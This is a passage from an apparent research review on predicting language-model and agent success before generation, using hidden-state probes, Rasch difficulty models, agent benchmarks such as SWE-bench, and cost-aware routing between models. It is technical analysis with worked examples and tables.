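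For AMC, Lugoloobi and colleagues used difficulty estimates based on the results of secondary-school students who sat the contests. They trained some probes to predict this human difficulty and others to predict GPT-OSS-20B's success rate. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Target | Predictor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Linear probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
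| Human difficulty | Word frequencies | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate | Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate | Word frequencies | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty remains predictable at every setting. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.87. But two factors unrelated to reasoning also make human difficulty easier to predict. Each difficulty score draws on many students, while each of GPT-OSS-20B's success rates comes from five answers. The human scores also stay the same at every effort level, whereas the model's success rates change.

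As reasoning effort rises, the problems that are hard for the model become less like the ones that are hard for students. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty the probe predicts for the model falls from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The probe still predicts the model's failures better than human difficulty does at every level, so it has learned more than how hard a student would find the problem.

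GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer on problems that students find hard, even when it can solve them comfortably, and this pattern strengthens at higher reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues see this as a key reason why the probes get worse, because length increasingly reflects how hard a problem is for humans instead of how likely the model is to fail. However, longer reasoning also goes with lower success in the same data, especially at higher effort, which means length does contain some information about failure. Length also can't weaken a probe directly, because the probe uses the model's internal state from before the reasoning starts.

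Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes problem difficulty harder to decode from its internal state before generation. They trained linear probes on the state at the last prompt token in six reasoning models and in similar models without this training. The probes predicted difficulty as estimated from the results of 32 models, an estimate that had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human difficulty levels in MATH. On programming problems, the gap in probe performance between the two groups was close to zero and had no consistent direction. So reasoning models still seem to represent how hard a problem is for language models in general. Their own failures may be harder to decode, but this study did not test that.

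### When the remaining failures are mostly luck

A stronger model can leave a predictor with less to work with. Suppose a model solves ten questions with probability 1.0, ten with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.8, and the results match these probabilities exactly. It gets 27 right and 3 wrong, which makes 81 pairs of a success and a failure. A predictor that knows every probability puts 48 pairs in the right order, ties on 25 and gets 8 wrong:

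$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{48 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 25}{81} \approx 0.75$$

If tasks are split equally among success probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a probe that predicted each task's probability exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.86. This maximum depends on the mix of probabilities, so a probe's AUROC can fall at high reasoning effort even if the probe is as good as it could be.

Rare failures don't always make success harder to predict. If a model always solves the same 90% of questions and always fails the rest, a perfect predictor still has an AUROC of 1. Consistent failures like these may have kept the AUROC high on MATH. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved 93% of AIME 2025 but only 92% of MATH, whose problems are mostly much easier, so some of the MATH failures are probably grading errors. AIME answers are whole numbers, while MATH answers can be expressions that an automatic grader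 fails to match. Such errors would recur on every attempt, and a probe could learn which questions produce them. More than half of the MATH problems that the model missed at high effort were also missed at low and medium effort and by two other models, so many of the failures were not due to chance.

The Rasch model helps show how much a gain in ability could explain. Suppose questions have three equally common difficulties, −1, 0 and 1. A language model with an ability of 0 has success probabilities of 73%, 50% and 27%, and raising its ability to 2 increases them to 95%, 88% and 73%. If a majority vote succeeds when at least three of five answers are right, the best possible AUROC for predicting that success barely changes, from 0.83 to 0.81. But the best possible Spearman correlation with success rates measured from five answers falls from 0.68 to 0.52, because the language model now answers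 many more questions correctly all five times.

This example is simplified, but its fall of 0.16 is close to the fall of 0.18 that Lugoloobi and colleagues observed on AMC. A gain in ability could therefore explain much of the fall in their correlation, but it explains much less of the 0.10 fall in AUROC.

### Reasoning that has not happened yet

Another explanation is that success at high effort depends on work the model has not yet done when the probe reads its state. A model that answers immediately has to do much of the necessary computation during the prefill. One that writes thousands of tokens can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The state at the end of the prompt may contain little information about whether this process will succeed.

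The results for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fit this explanation better than they fit rare failures.

| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH AUROC | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 0.846 | 94.5% | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | 0.739 | 88.4% | 0.640 |

On GSM8K, the reasoning model failed about twice as often as the other model, but its failures were harder to predict. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because AUROCs were also low (0.769 and 0.666) for the base Qwen2.5-7B model, which has had no post-training.

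Campos and colleagues' results on code support the same conclusion. When the programming language stayed the same, probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success much better after it had written its program than before. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the timing made almost no difference.

Bulut found a similar contrast between two small reasoning models. For each model, he excluded the problems it solved almost immediately. Ministral-3 3B solved 0% of its remaining problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 E4B solved 10% to 12% of its own remaining problems at every limit. A predictor that used only the question's text and difficulty level had an AUROC of 1.0 for Gemma and about 0.7 for Ministral, whose success depended on how long it reasoned. There were only 17 test problems, so this is suggestive at most.

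An outcome can depend on later reasoning and still be predictable. In Bulut's data on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model's success rate on other attempts at a problem predicted each result far better than a probe on the first few tokens did. Most of the model's failures were therefore predictable in principle, and the probe missed part of what made them predictable.

The word-frequency baseline, which doesn't use hidden states, also predicted success less well at high effort. Its correlation with success rates fell by 0.17, almost as much as the probe's, and its AUROC on AMC fell from 0.692 to 0.625. At least part of the problem must therefore come from the outcomes themselves, not from how the model represents them. This is further evidence against the idea, based on the 30 AIME problems, that the signal survives at high effort in a nonlinear form.

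Success can still be fairly predictable when a newer model reasons, as Hong and colleagues showed with a graph-based assessor for Qwen3.8-27B on optimisation problems. The structure of those problems may be a better guide to their difficulty than the wording of a contest question is to its difficulty.

### What waiting would buy

If the missing information appears during reasoning, an operator could wait to make the prediction until shortly after the model starts reasoning. Afzal and colleagues tested this by training probes before the model's chain of thought and at ten points during it. The table gives their accuracy on balanced test sets, where random guessing is right 50% of the time. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and Cn-k12 contains exercises from Chinese schools.

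| Model | Problems | Before generation | 10% written | 50% written | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 60.0% | 51.5% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 64.7% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 71.7% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Cn-k12 | 67.1% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

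Halfway through the response, predictions had improved by at most 2.4 points. On AQuA, they were about 10 points worse after a tenth of the response than before it began, perhaps because the latest token's state held less information about the question. Mistral's large gain at the end of its AQuA responses comes partly from their wording. When its answer wasn't among the options, the response often included a remark that the question might be wrong, and the BERT text baseline reached 71.8% on the finished responses.

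The probe could predict success about as well as it ever would before the model had settled on an answer. When Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama halfway through each of 100 Olympiad problems and asked for an answer, only 28% of its replies matched the answer it gave when allowed to finish.

These models wrote a few hundred tokens per problem, so the results may not apply to models that write thousands. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that a probe's AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 0.686 after the first reasoning step to 0.852 at the end. The first figure is lower than the 0.739 that Lugoloobi and colleagues got for the same model on MATH before generation, though Yuan and colleagues trained on only 100 problems, compared with 6,000. For Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, the probe did about as well after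 the first step (0.787) as at the end (0.800). Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models spread their computation over a longer response.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports a much higher early score, an AUROC of 0.84 after four reasoning tokens for Qwen3-8B on MATH. However, half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest, and the model solved 85% of the first group and 32% of the second. Knowing only which group a problem belonged to would give an AUROC of 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so the probe may partly have predicted which problems the model could finish within that limit. The paper has no probe at the end of the prompt for comparison,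 so its results can't show whether waiting for the first reasoning tokens improved the prediction.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes that comparison. The model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, solved logic puzzles, and the probe read its states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities that the model had assigned to its own tokens. A second set of 1,164 puzzles allowed a stricter test:

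| Information available to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities and features of the question | 0.681 |
| The same, plus the state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 |
| The same, plus the states over the first 48 tokens | 0.758 |

Waiting for 48 tokens improved prediction by 0.049 over the prompt alone, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.089. The gain may come largely from detecting wrong answers that the model is about to give too early. When the wrong answer to a puzzle came sooner than the right one, the probe scored the right one higher 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the other pairs. A word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens distinguished right from wrong answers to the same puzzle about as well as the probe did, so an operator might not need the hidden states. On GSM8K, adding hidden states from the first 96 tokens to token probabilities and features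 of the problem improved prediction by 0.059, but the interval included zero, running from −0.039 to 0.156.

Bulut also tested predictions further into the reasoning of his two small models, at four points between 128 and 2,048 tokens. Eight of the ten estimated gains over a question-only predictor were negative, and none was distinguishable from zero. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit, but by 2,048 tokens an operator has already spent a good deal of compute on reasoning.

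## Predicting success on multi-step agent tasks

An agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, the agent gets a bug report from a real Python project and a copy of the project's code. It reads files, edits them and runs programs, often for dozens of steps, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests. A forecast made before the first step has to account for both how well the model reasons and what the agent will find in the code.

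### Missing information, varying runs and costly labels

The prompt leaves out much of what decides the outcome. The bug may be in one function or involve a dozen files, and the tests may check behaviour that the bug report doesn't mention. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, give two examples from Django, a web framework. Their predictor rated both tasks as almost exactly average for the benchmark, but agents solved one 72% of the time and the other 9%. An OpenAI audit had flagged the harder task because its description lacked necessary information, and had discussed the easier one as a case of contamination, where models may have seen the solution in training.

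A model's result on the same task can also vary between runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed data in which two models attempted each of 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. The first model had both successes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the second on 35%.

Labels are expensive too. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, report that one pass over SWE-bench Verified in mid-2026 cost between $715 and $935 for three frontier models, or $1.43 to $1.87 per label. Ten attempts at every task would cost at least $7,000 for a single agent. (EarlyEval itself saves money by stopping a run once the outcome looks clear, so it needs part of the run.)

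### Ability minus difficulty

Because of this cost, researchers pool the results of many agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this with the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. The test-takers here are agents, and Ge and colleagues split each agent's ability into a part for the language model, $\theta_m$, and a part for the scaffold, $\theta_s$:

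$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$. The estimated ability is 2.61 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.46 for the scaffold mini-SWE-agent. On a task of difficulty 0.41, the average for the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 2.61 − 0.46 − 0.41 = 1.74, which gives an 85% chance of success. On a task of difficulty 2.91, the average for the harder benchmark GSO, the chance is 32%. Both averages leave out tasks that no agent solved, so these figures are higher than the agent's expected success rate on the full benchmarks.

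Splitting the ability lets the model combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, as long as they share some language models or scaffolds. It can also forecast how a known language model will perform with a known scaffold when the two haven't been paired before. On tasks that other agents had attempted, these forecasts had AUROCs of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The estimates of scaffold ability are less reliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. A high estimate for one of these may be due to the language model it ran with.

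### Estimating the difficulty of an untried task

A new task has no results from which to estimate $\beta_j$, so Ge and colleagues predict it from a description:

1. Fit abilities and difficulties to the results on tasks that agents have attempted.
2. Convert each of these tasks into a list of numbers.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the difficulties from the numbers.
4. For a new task, compute its numbers, predict its difficulty, and put that into the formula with the agent's known ability.

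They get the numbers in two ways. The first is to give DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the task description, the reference solution and a question about how difficult the task is, then use the hidden state at the last token as an embedding.

The second is a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 12 of them, including how much specialised knowledge the task needs, how much of the solution the description gives away, and how complex the actual code change is. GPT-5.4 supplies the other three, acting as an "auditor agent" with access to the repository. It is told to run 8 to 15 exploratory commands without trying to solve the task, then rate features such as the size of the codebase and how widely the fix is likely to be spread.

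The study covers four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and GSO, in which agents try to make programs run faster. The table gives AUROCs on tasks left out of training. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate, and the upper limit comes from fitting the task difficulties directly to the test results.

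| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Upper limit | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The baseline scores well above 0.5 although it has no information about the tasks, because the test compares attempts by different agents. If one agent solves 80% of tasks and another solves 20%, knowing only which agent made each attempt gives an AUROC of 0.80. Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in results from 17 benchmarks, where giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. The scores in the table therefore can't be compared with those of a probe for a single model. The useful figure is the gain over the baseline, which is 0.12 for SWE-bench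 Verified and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the others.

Forecasts were less accurate when an entire benchmark was left out of training. With training on the other three benchmarks, the ratings reached 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for baselines that use only the language model's average success rate.

### What a user has before a real task

The embeddings in the table include the reference solution, and Claude saw both the solution and the tests when it rated features, even those that concern only the description. This suits the study's main purpose of helping benchmark designers, who have all this material. But the results overstate how well a user could predict success on a new bug, which has no reference solution and often no tests that the fix must pass.

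Ge and colleagues also repeated the ratings with less information, which makes it possible to estimate the gain a user would get. The table shows each version's gain in AUROC over the baseline.

| Information used | Who has it in advance | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Everyone | +0.068 | +0.062 | −0.008 | +0.057 |
| Adding the repository | Anyone who lets an agent explore it | +0.079 | +0.079 | −0.005 | +0.064 |
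| Adding the tests | Benchmark designers, some users | +0.115 | +0.092 | +0.010 | +0.065 |
| Adding the solution | Someone who has already solved the task | +0.127 | +0.094 | +0.056 | +0.067 |

A user with the description and the repository would get about three-fifths of the full gain on SWE-bench Verified, but none of it on GSO. GSO's descriptions contain little more than the name of the function to speed up, and most of the useful information is in the optimised code. On Terminal-Bench, the description provides nearly all of the gain, perhaps because the instructions state the whole task.

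The auditor agent adds at most 0.017. It can be used in advance, but it requires a short agent run for every task, so it is hard to justify unless the real run is much longer.

Even the first row may overstate how well success can be predicted on a private codebase. The prompt for rating SWE-bench descriptions included the task's identifier, and Claude may have seen the published fix in training.

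### Forecasts from descriptions across many benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer avoid the problem of agent ability by predicting difficulty directly and scoring only how well the predictions rank tasks within a benchmark. Their data cover 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, in areas such as coding, web navigation, cybersecurity and office work. Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are closer to question answering than to agent work.

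For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads descriptions of the task, the environment and the available actions, and writes out its reasoning. A small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then processes this text and computes its own uncertainty about each next token, measured by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 0 if the small model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. The predictor uses the average entropy and other summaries, such as whether it rises or falls through the text. The full version adds entropies from four more small models, a text embedding of the reasoning, and facts about the benchmark. The table gives Spearman correlations with difficulties estimated from the agents' results.

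| Features | Benchmarks in the training data | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Using all the features gives correlations well above those from length alone, but they are still low. The embedding alone was barely better than length on familiar benchmarks and worse on new ones. In a separate comparison of formulas, a linear regression correctly ordered 68% of pairs of tasks from the same benchmark when the benchmark was familiar and 60% when it was new, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest did slightly better than linear regression on familiar benchmarks (0.475 against 0.451) but much worse on new ones (0.130 against 0.295). Boosted trees had also transferred poorly from trivia.

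Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing the approach's features takes about 4 million tokens, compared with about 100 million for running agents ten times on each of 100 tasks.

Embedding the instruction itself may work better than embedding a model's reasoning about it. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) embedded the instructions for 9,299 tasks and reported a correlation of 0.263 within benchmarks. Adding the environment, the available actions and the correct answer raised it only to 0.298. Adding the solution helped much more in Ge and colleagues' embeddings for SWE-bench Verified, where it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.824. How much the solution helps probably depends on the type of task, since a code change shows how much work a repair takes, while a short final answer may not.

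### Asking the agent before it starts

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let models inspect the repository before estimating their chance of success on each of 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The models could read files and the project's history but couldn't run or change any code. Each AUROC covers a single model, so the baseline is 0.5.

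| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before starting | AUROC after seeing the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's first score is wide, from 0.49 to 0.78, and none of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The stated probabilities were far too high. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish one task from another.

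Claude's success rate of 27% is also far below the 85% that Ge and colleagues' formula predicts for an average SWE-bench Pro task with mini-SWE-agent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because their average omits unsolved tasks and the two studies may have run the model differently. It is also unclear how accurate the formula's probabilities are, because Ge and colleagues report only AUROCs.

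### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied a related problem, predicting failure while an agent is working. They wanted to know whether such predictors detect that a run is going wrong or only that the task is hard, the question Bulut had asked about mathematical reasoning. To separate the two, they used collections in which the same model had attempted the same task several times:

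| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | three Llama 3 models |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

The first, second and fourth collections contain coding tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten domains. For each predictor, the researchers computed one AUROC over all runs and another that compares successes only with failures by the same model on the same task. The table shows the results for the SWE-agent runs. The predictor in the last row uses only how often the model's other attempts at the task failed.

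| Information used | All runs | Same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Other attempts at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Early in a run, the predictor mostly identifies hard tasks and barely predicts which attempts at a given task will fail. Its predictions of individual failures improve later in the run. This improvement also appears among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so it isn't just a result of short runs dropping out. On SWE-rebench, however, even after 20 turns the predictor was still at chance in separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures of individual runs were harder to detect for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66.

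The team then tested whether hidden states could predict failure earlier. For the two models in the fourth collection, they fed the stored tokens of each run back into the model that had produced them, stopping after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns. They saved the last token's hidden state from four layers and trained linear probes to predict the outcome, always testing on tasks not in the training data.

Within a task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn was significantly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. The Laguna result makes a true AUROC above about 0.55 unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one of 0.53. The test left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, so it provides little evidence about very long runs.

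Across all Laguna runs, the probes did worse than a baseline that used only the number of turns and tokens so far. The baseline's AUROC was higher by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Among runs of the same task, the baseline, like the probes, did no better than chance.

### What this means before the first turn

A forecast made before the first turn can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. The results after one to ten turns suggest that this limitation matters little at first, because the early part of a run contains little information about how that particular run will end. Waiting a few turns might still improve the estimate of the task's difficulty, because the agent will have read code that wasn't in the prompt.

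Luck also limits prediction less than the length of the runs might suggest. On SWE-rebench, the success rate of a task's other attempts predicts a run's outcome with an AUROC of 0.974. Most failures therefore recur across attempts, and a predictor with enough information about the task could in principle forecast them. A simple predictor that used the words of the bug report and the repository's name reached only 0.616.

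Better features close part of this gap. EarlyEval's predictor, applied before the agent acted, scored up to 0.72 on the same tasks. But its features can include properties of the reference solution, such as the size of the patch, so a user without that solution might not be able to match that score.

On LiveClawBench, predicting success from the difficulty tier and domain that the benchmark's creators had assigned to each task gave an AUROC of 0.826, higher than that of a predictor that observed the run. The creators probably knew what a solution required, which a user often doesn't, and the result comes from only 134 tasks, so it may not generalise. Still, it suggests that an informed person's rating is worth collecting when available.

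Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues placed their first probe after the first turn, so their results don't show whether the agent's hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts a task's difficulty better than the task's text does.

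## Using the predictions to choose models, set budgets and decline questions

An operator can use a success prediction to send the question to a different model, change how much computation it gets, or decline to answer it. To make these decisions, the operator weighs the probability of success against the computation required and the harm of a wrong answer, so the predictions need to be calibrated as well as rank questions correctly.

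### A rule for choosing a model

Let $\hat{p}_i(x)$ be the predicted chance that model $i$ answers question $x$ correctly, and let $\hat{c}_i$ be the model's expected cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the model with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_i$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much success the operator will give up to save money. At zero, the rule ignores cost.

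Suppose we score each model by its predicted chance of success minus a weight times its cost, and choose the model with the higher score. A small model has a predicted chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and a large one has 0.92 and 1.0. At a weight of 0.1, the small model scores 0.79 and the large one 0.82, so we choose the large one. At a weight of 0.2, they score 0.78 and 0.72, so we choose the small one. The choice switches at a weight of 0.12/0.9, or about 0.13, which is the difference in predicted success divided by the difference in cost.

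Now suppose the small model's probe is overconfident and halves every predicted chance of failure. Its prediction for this question rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The order of its predictions hasn't changed, so its AUROC stays the same. But the large model's apparent advantage shrinks to 0.02, and the router now switches to the small model at a weight of about 0.02. At a weight of 0.1, the router picks the small model and gives up 12 percentage points of success for a saving that the operator didn't consider worth the loss.

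Recalibrating each probe corrects this error, but it can't add ranking information that the scores lack. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) tested systems that pick the most confident of several agents. In one setting, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. But in two settings with Gemma models, picking the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 points worse than picking at random.

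Choosing the highest of several predictions also biases the chosen prediction upward. Suppose two models each have a true success probability of 0.7, and each model's probe independently outputs either 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance. Each probe is right on average, but the higher of the two outputs is 0.8 three times out of four, so it averages 0.75. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured a similar effect when a verifier picked one of 16 answers. After ordinary calibration, the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 pairs of generator and verifier. Calibrating again on the selected predictions removes most of the bias.

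### What routing saved on mathematics

Lugoloobi and colleagues routed between five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. Each option had its own probe and answered by majority vote over five samples. Costs use the hosting company Fireworks AI's prices, which were $0.20 per million tokens for the two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-OSS-20B cost $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Most of the difference in cost comes from answer length, since the totals imply about 5,300 tokens per answer for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and about 650 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

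The table shows results on the 5,000 MATH test problems. The embedding router estimates question difficulty and model ability from text embeddings. Perfect foresight uses the recorded outcomes to pick the cheapest option that succeeds.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
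| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Embedding router | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Probe router, weight 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, weight 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect foresight | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With a weight of 0.10, the probe router matched the accuracy of high effort at 69% lower cost, in line with the headline saving of about 70%. But always using medium effort costs 71% less than high effort and loses only 0.6 points, so the router gains 0.7 points over medium effort for 7% more money. The result with a weight of zero is more impressive, because the router was more accurate than any single option and cost a third less than high effort.

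Perfect foresight scores another 2.6 points higher at a quarter of the cost. No predictor could close the whole gap, because perfect foresight also benefits from lucky votes that can't be predicted. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that routing can also lower accuracy, because a router may correct many of the default model's failures but lose even more questions that the default model had right.

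On AIME 2025, the router and high effort each solved 28 of the 30 problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router cut the cost by 37%, but their dollar figures ($1.15 against $1.75) give 34%. The router sent 14 problems to cheaper options, 13 of them to medium effort. High effort solved only three problems that medium effort missed, and no option solved a problem that high effort missed. About one time in seven, 14 problems chosen at random would include none of those three, and the researchers tried many weights on the same 30 problems. The result is therefore weak evidence that the probes identified which problems needed high effort.

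Lugoloobi and colleagues say the router selects Math-7B on GSM8K, where that model gets 94.5% of questions right, compared with 94.4% for high-effort GPT-OSS at about five times the cost. But in their routing table, the router split most of the questions about evenly between Math-7B and low-effort GPT-OSS, and got 94.5% right for $0.47. Always using Math-7B gives the same accuracy for $0.43 and needs no probes.

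A cascade needs only one probe. It uses the small model when predicted success is above a threshold and the large model otherwise. With Math-7B and medium-effort GPT-OSS, a cascade with a threshold of 0.6 matched the large model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

### What the predictions cost

Each probe needs its own model to read the prompt, so a pool of five options requires five prefills per question. The three effort settings of GPT-OSS-20B each require a separate prefill because the setting is part of the prompt and changes the hidden states.

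In an appendix, Lugoloobi and colleagues add the price of these readings and call it minimal. A rough estimate supports this for short questions. At Fireworks prices, five readings of a 100-token problem cost about $0.00006, or 30 cents for all of MATH. The router costs above come from the appendix, which lists $26.18 for a weight of zero. Another of their tables lists $28.37 even though it apparently leaves out prompt costs, so the two must also differ in some other way.

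Long prompts make the five readings expensive. With a 10,000-token document and a 500-token answer, the readings cost $0.0061, about seven times the price of having GPT-OSS-20B read the document and answer directly. The operator also has to keep every candidate model loaded to get its hidden states, and per-token prices don't reflect that cost.

Labels cost more than prompts in this experiment. Five answers from every option cost $77.49 for the 5,000 test problems, so labelling the 7,500 training and validation problems would cost about $116. At a weight of 0.10, the router saves about half a cent per question compared with high effort, so it would need to handle about 21,000 questions to recover that cost. Compared with medium effort, it never recovers it. If a new model replaces GPT-OSS-20B, the operator has to relabel its three settings, which costs about $84, and refit their probes.

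### One reading for the whole pool

A text embedding avoids the repeated prefills because every candidate's predictor can use the same embedding. The predictors can also share the hidden states of a single open model. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt through one such model and trained a small neural network on the hidden states to predict the success of every candidate at once, including closed models. Using Qwen3.5-35B to process the prompts added 0.76% to the cost of an answer and 0.79% to the waiting time. Replacing a candidate requires new labels and refitting the network, but the same open model can still process the prompts.

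They tested three pools of models. The last two columns give the gain over always using the best single model.

| Pool | Best single model | Perfect foresight | Hidden-state router | Best embedding router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 89.3% | +10.9 points | +8.3 points |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 92.0% | +4.2 points | +2.8 points |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 89.4% | +1.2 points | +1.1 points |

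For the large models, Varshney and colleagues report a saving of 74% compared with the most expensive model in the pool. Compared with the most accurate one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the saving is 51%. In the mixed pool, which includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all nine models were right on more than half the questions, so there was little to gain from choosing between them. Four of the five embedding routers did worse in this pool than always using the best model.

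The large-model pool combines ten benchmarks, so a router can gain a lot by learning which model is strongest on each. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. On familiar benchmarks, a nearest-neighbour router using embeddings did about as well as looking up the best model for the question's benchmark and topic. The team then left out one benchmark at a time and scored each router by success minus weighted cost, averaged over 13 weights.

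| Router on unfamiliar benchmarks | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

The embedding router did no better than always using one model. On average, about 80% of an unfamiliar question's nearest neighbours came from a single training benchmark, which was rarely the one that best predicted which model to choose. Using hidden states helped on both RouterBench and SPROUT. The gain was smaller on SPROUT, which is the fairer test because Torti and colleagues chose the layer after exploring RouterBench. Computing the hidden state takes no more work than computing this embedding, because both come from models of about 7 billion parameters and the hidden-state pass stops at layer 21 of 28.

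### Setting the number of samples

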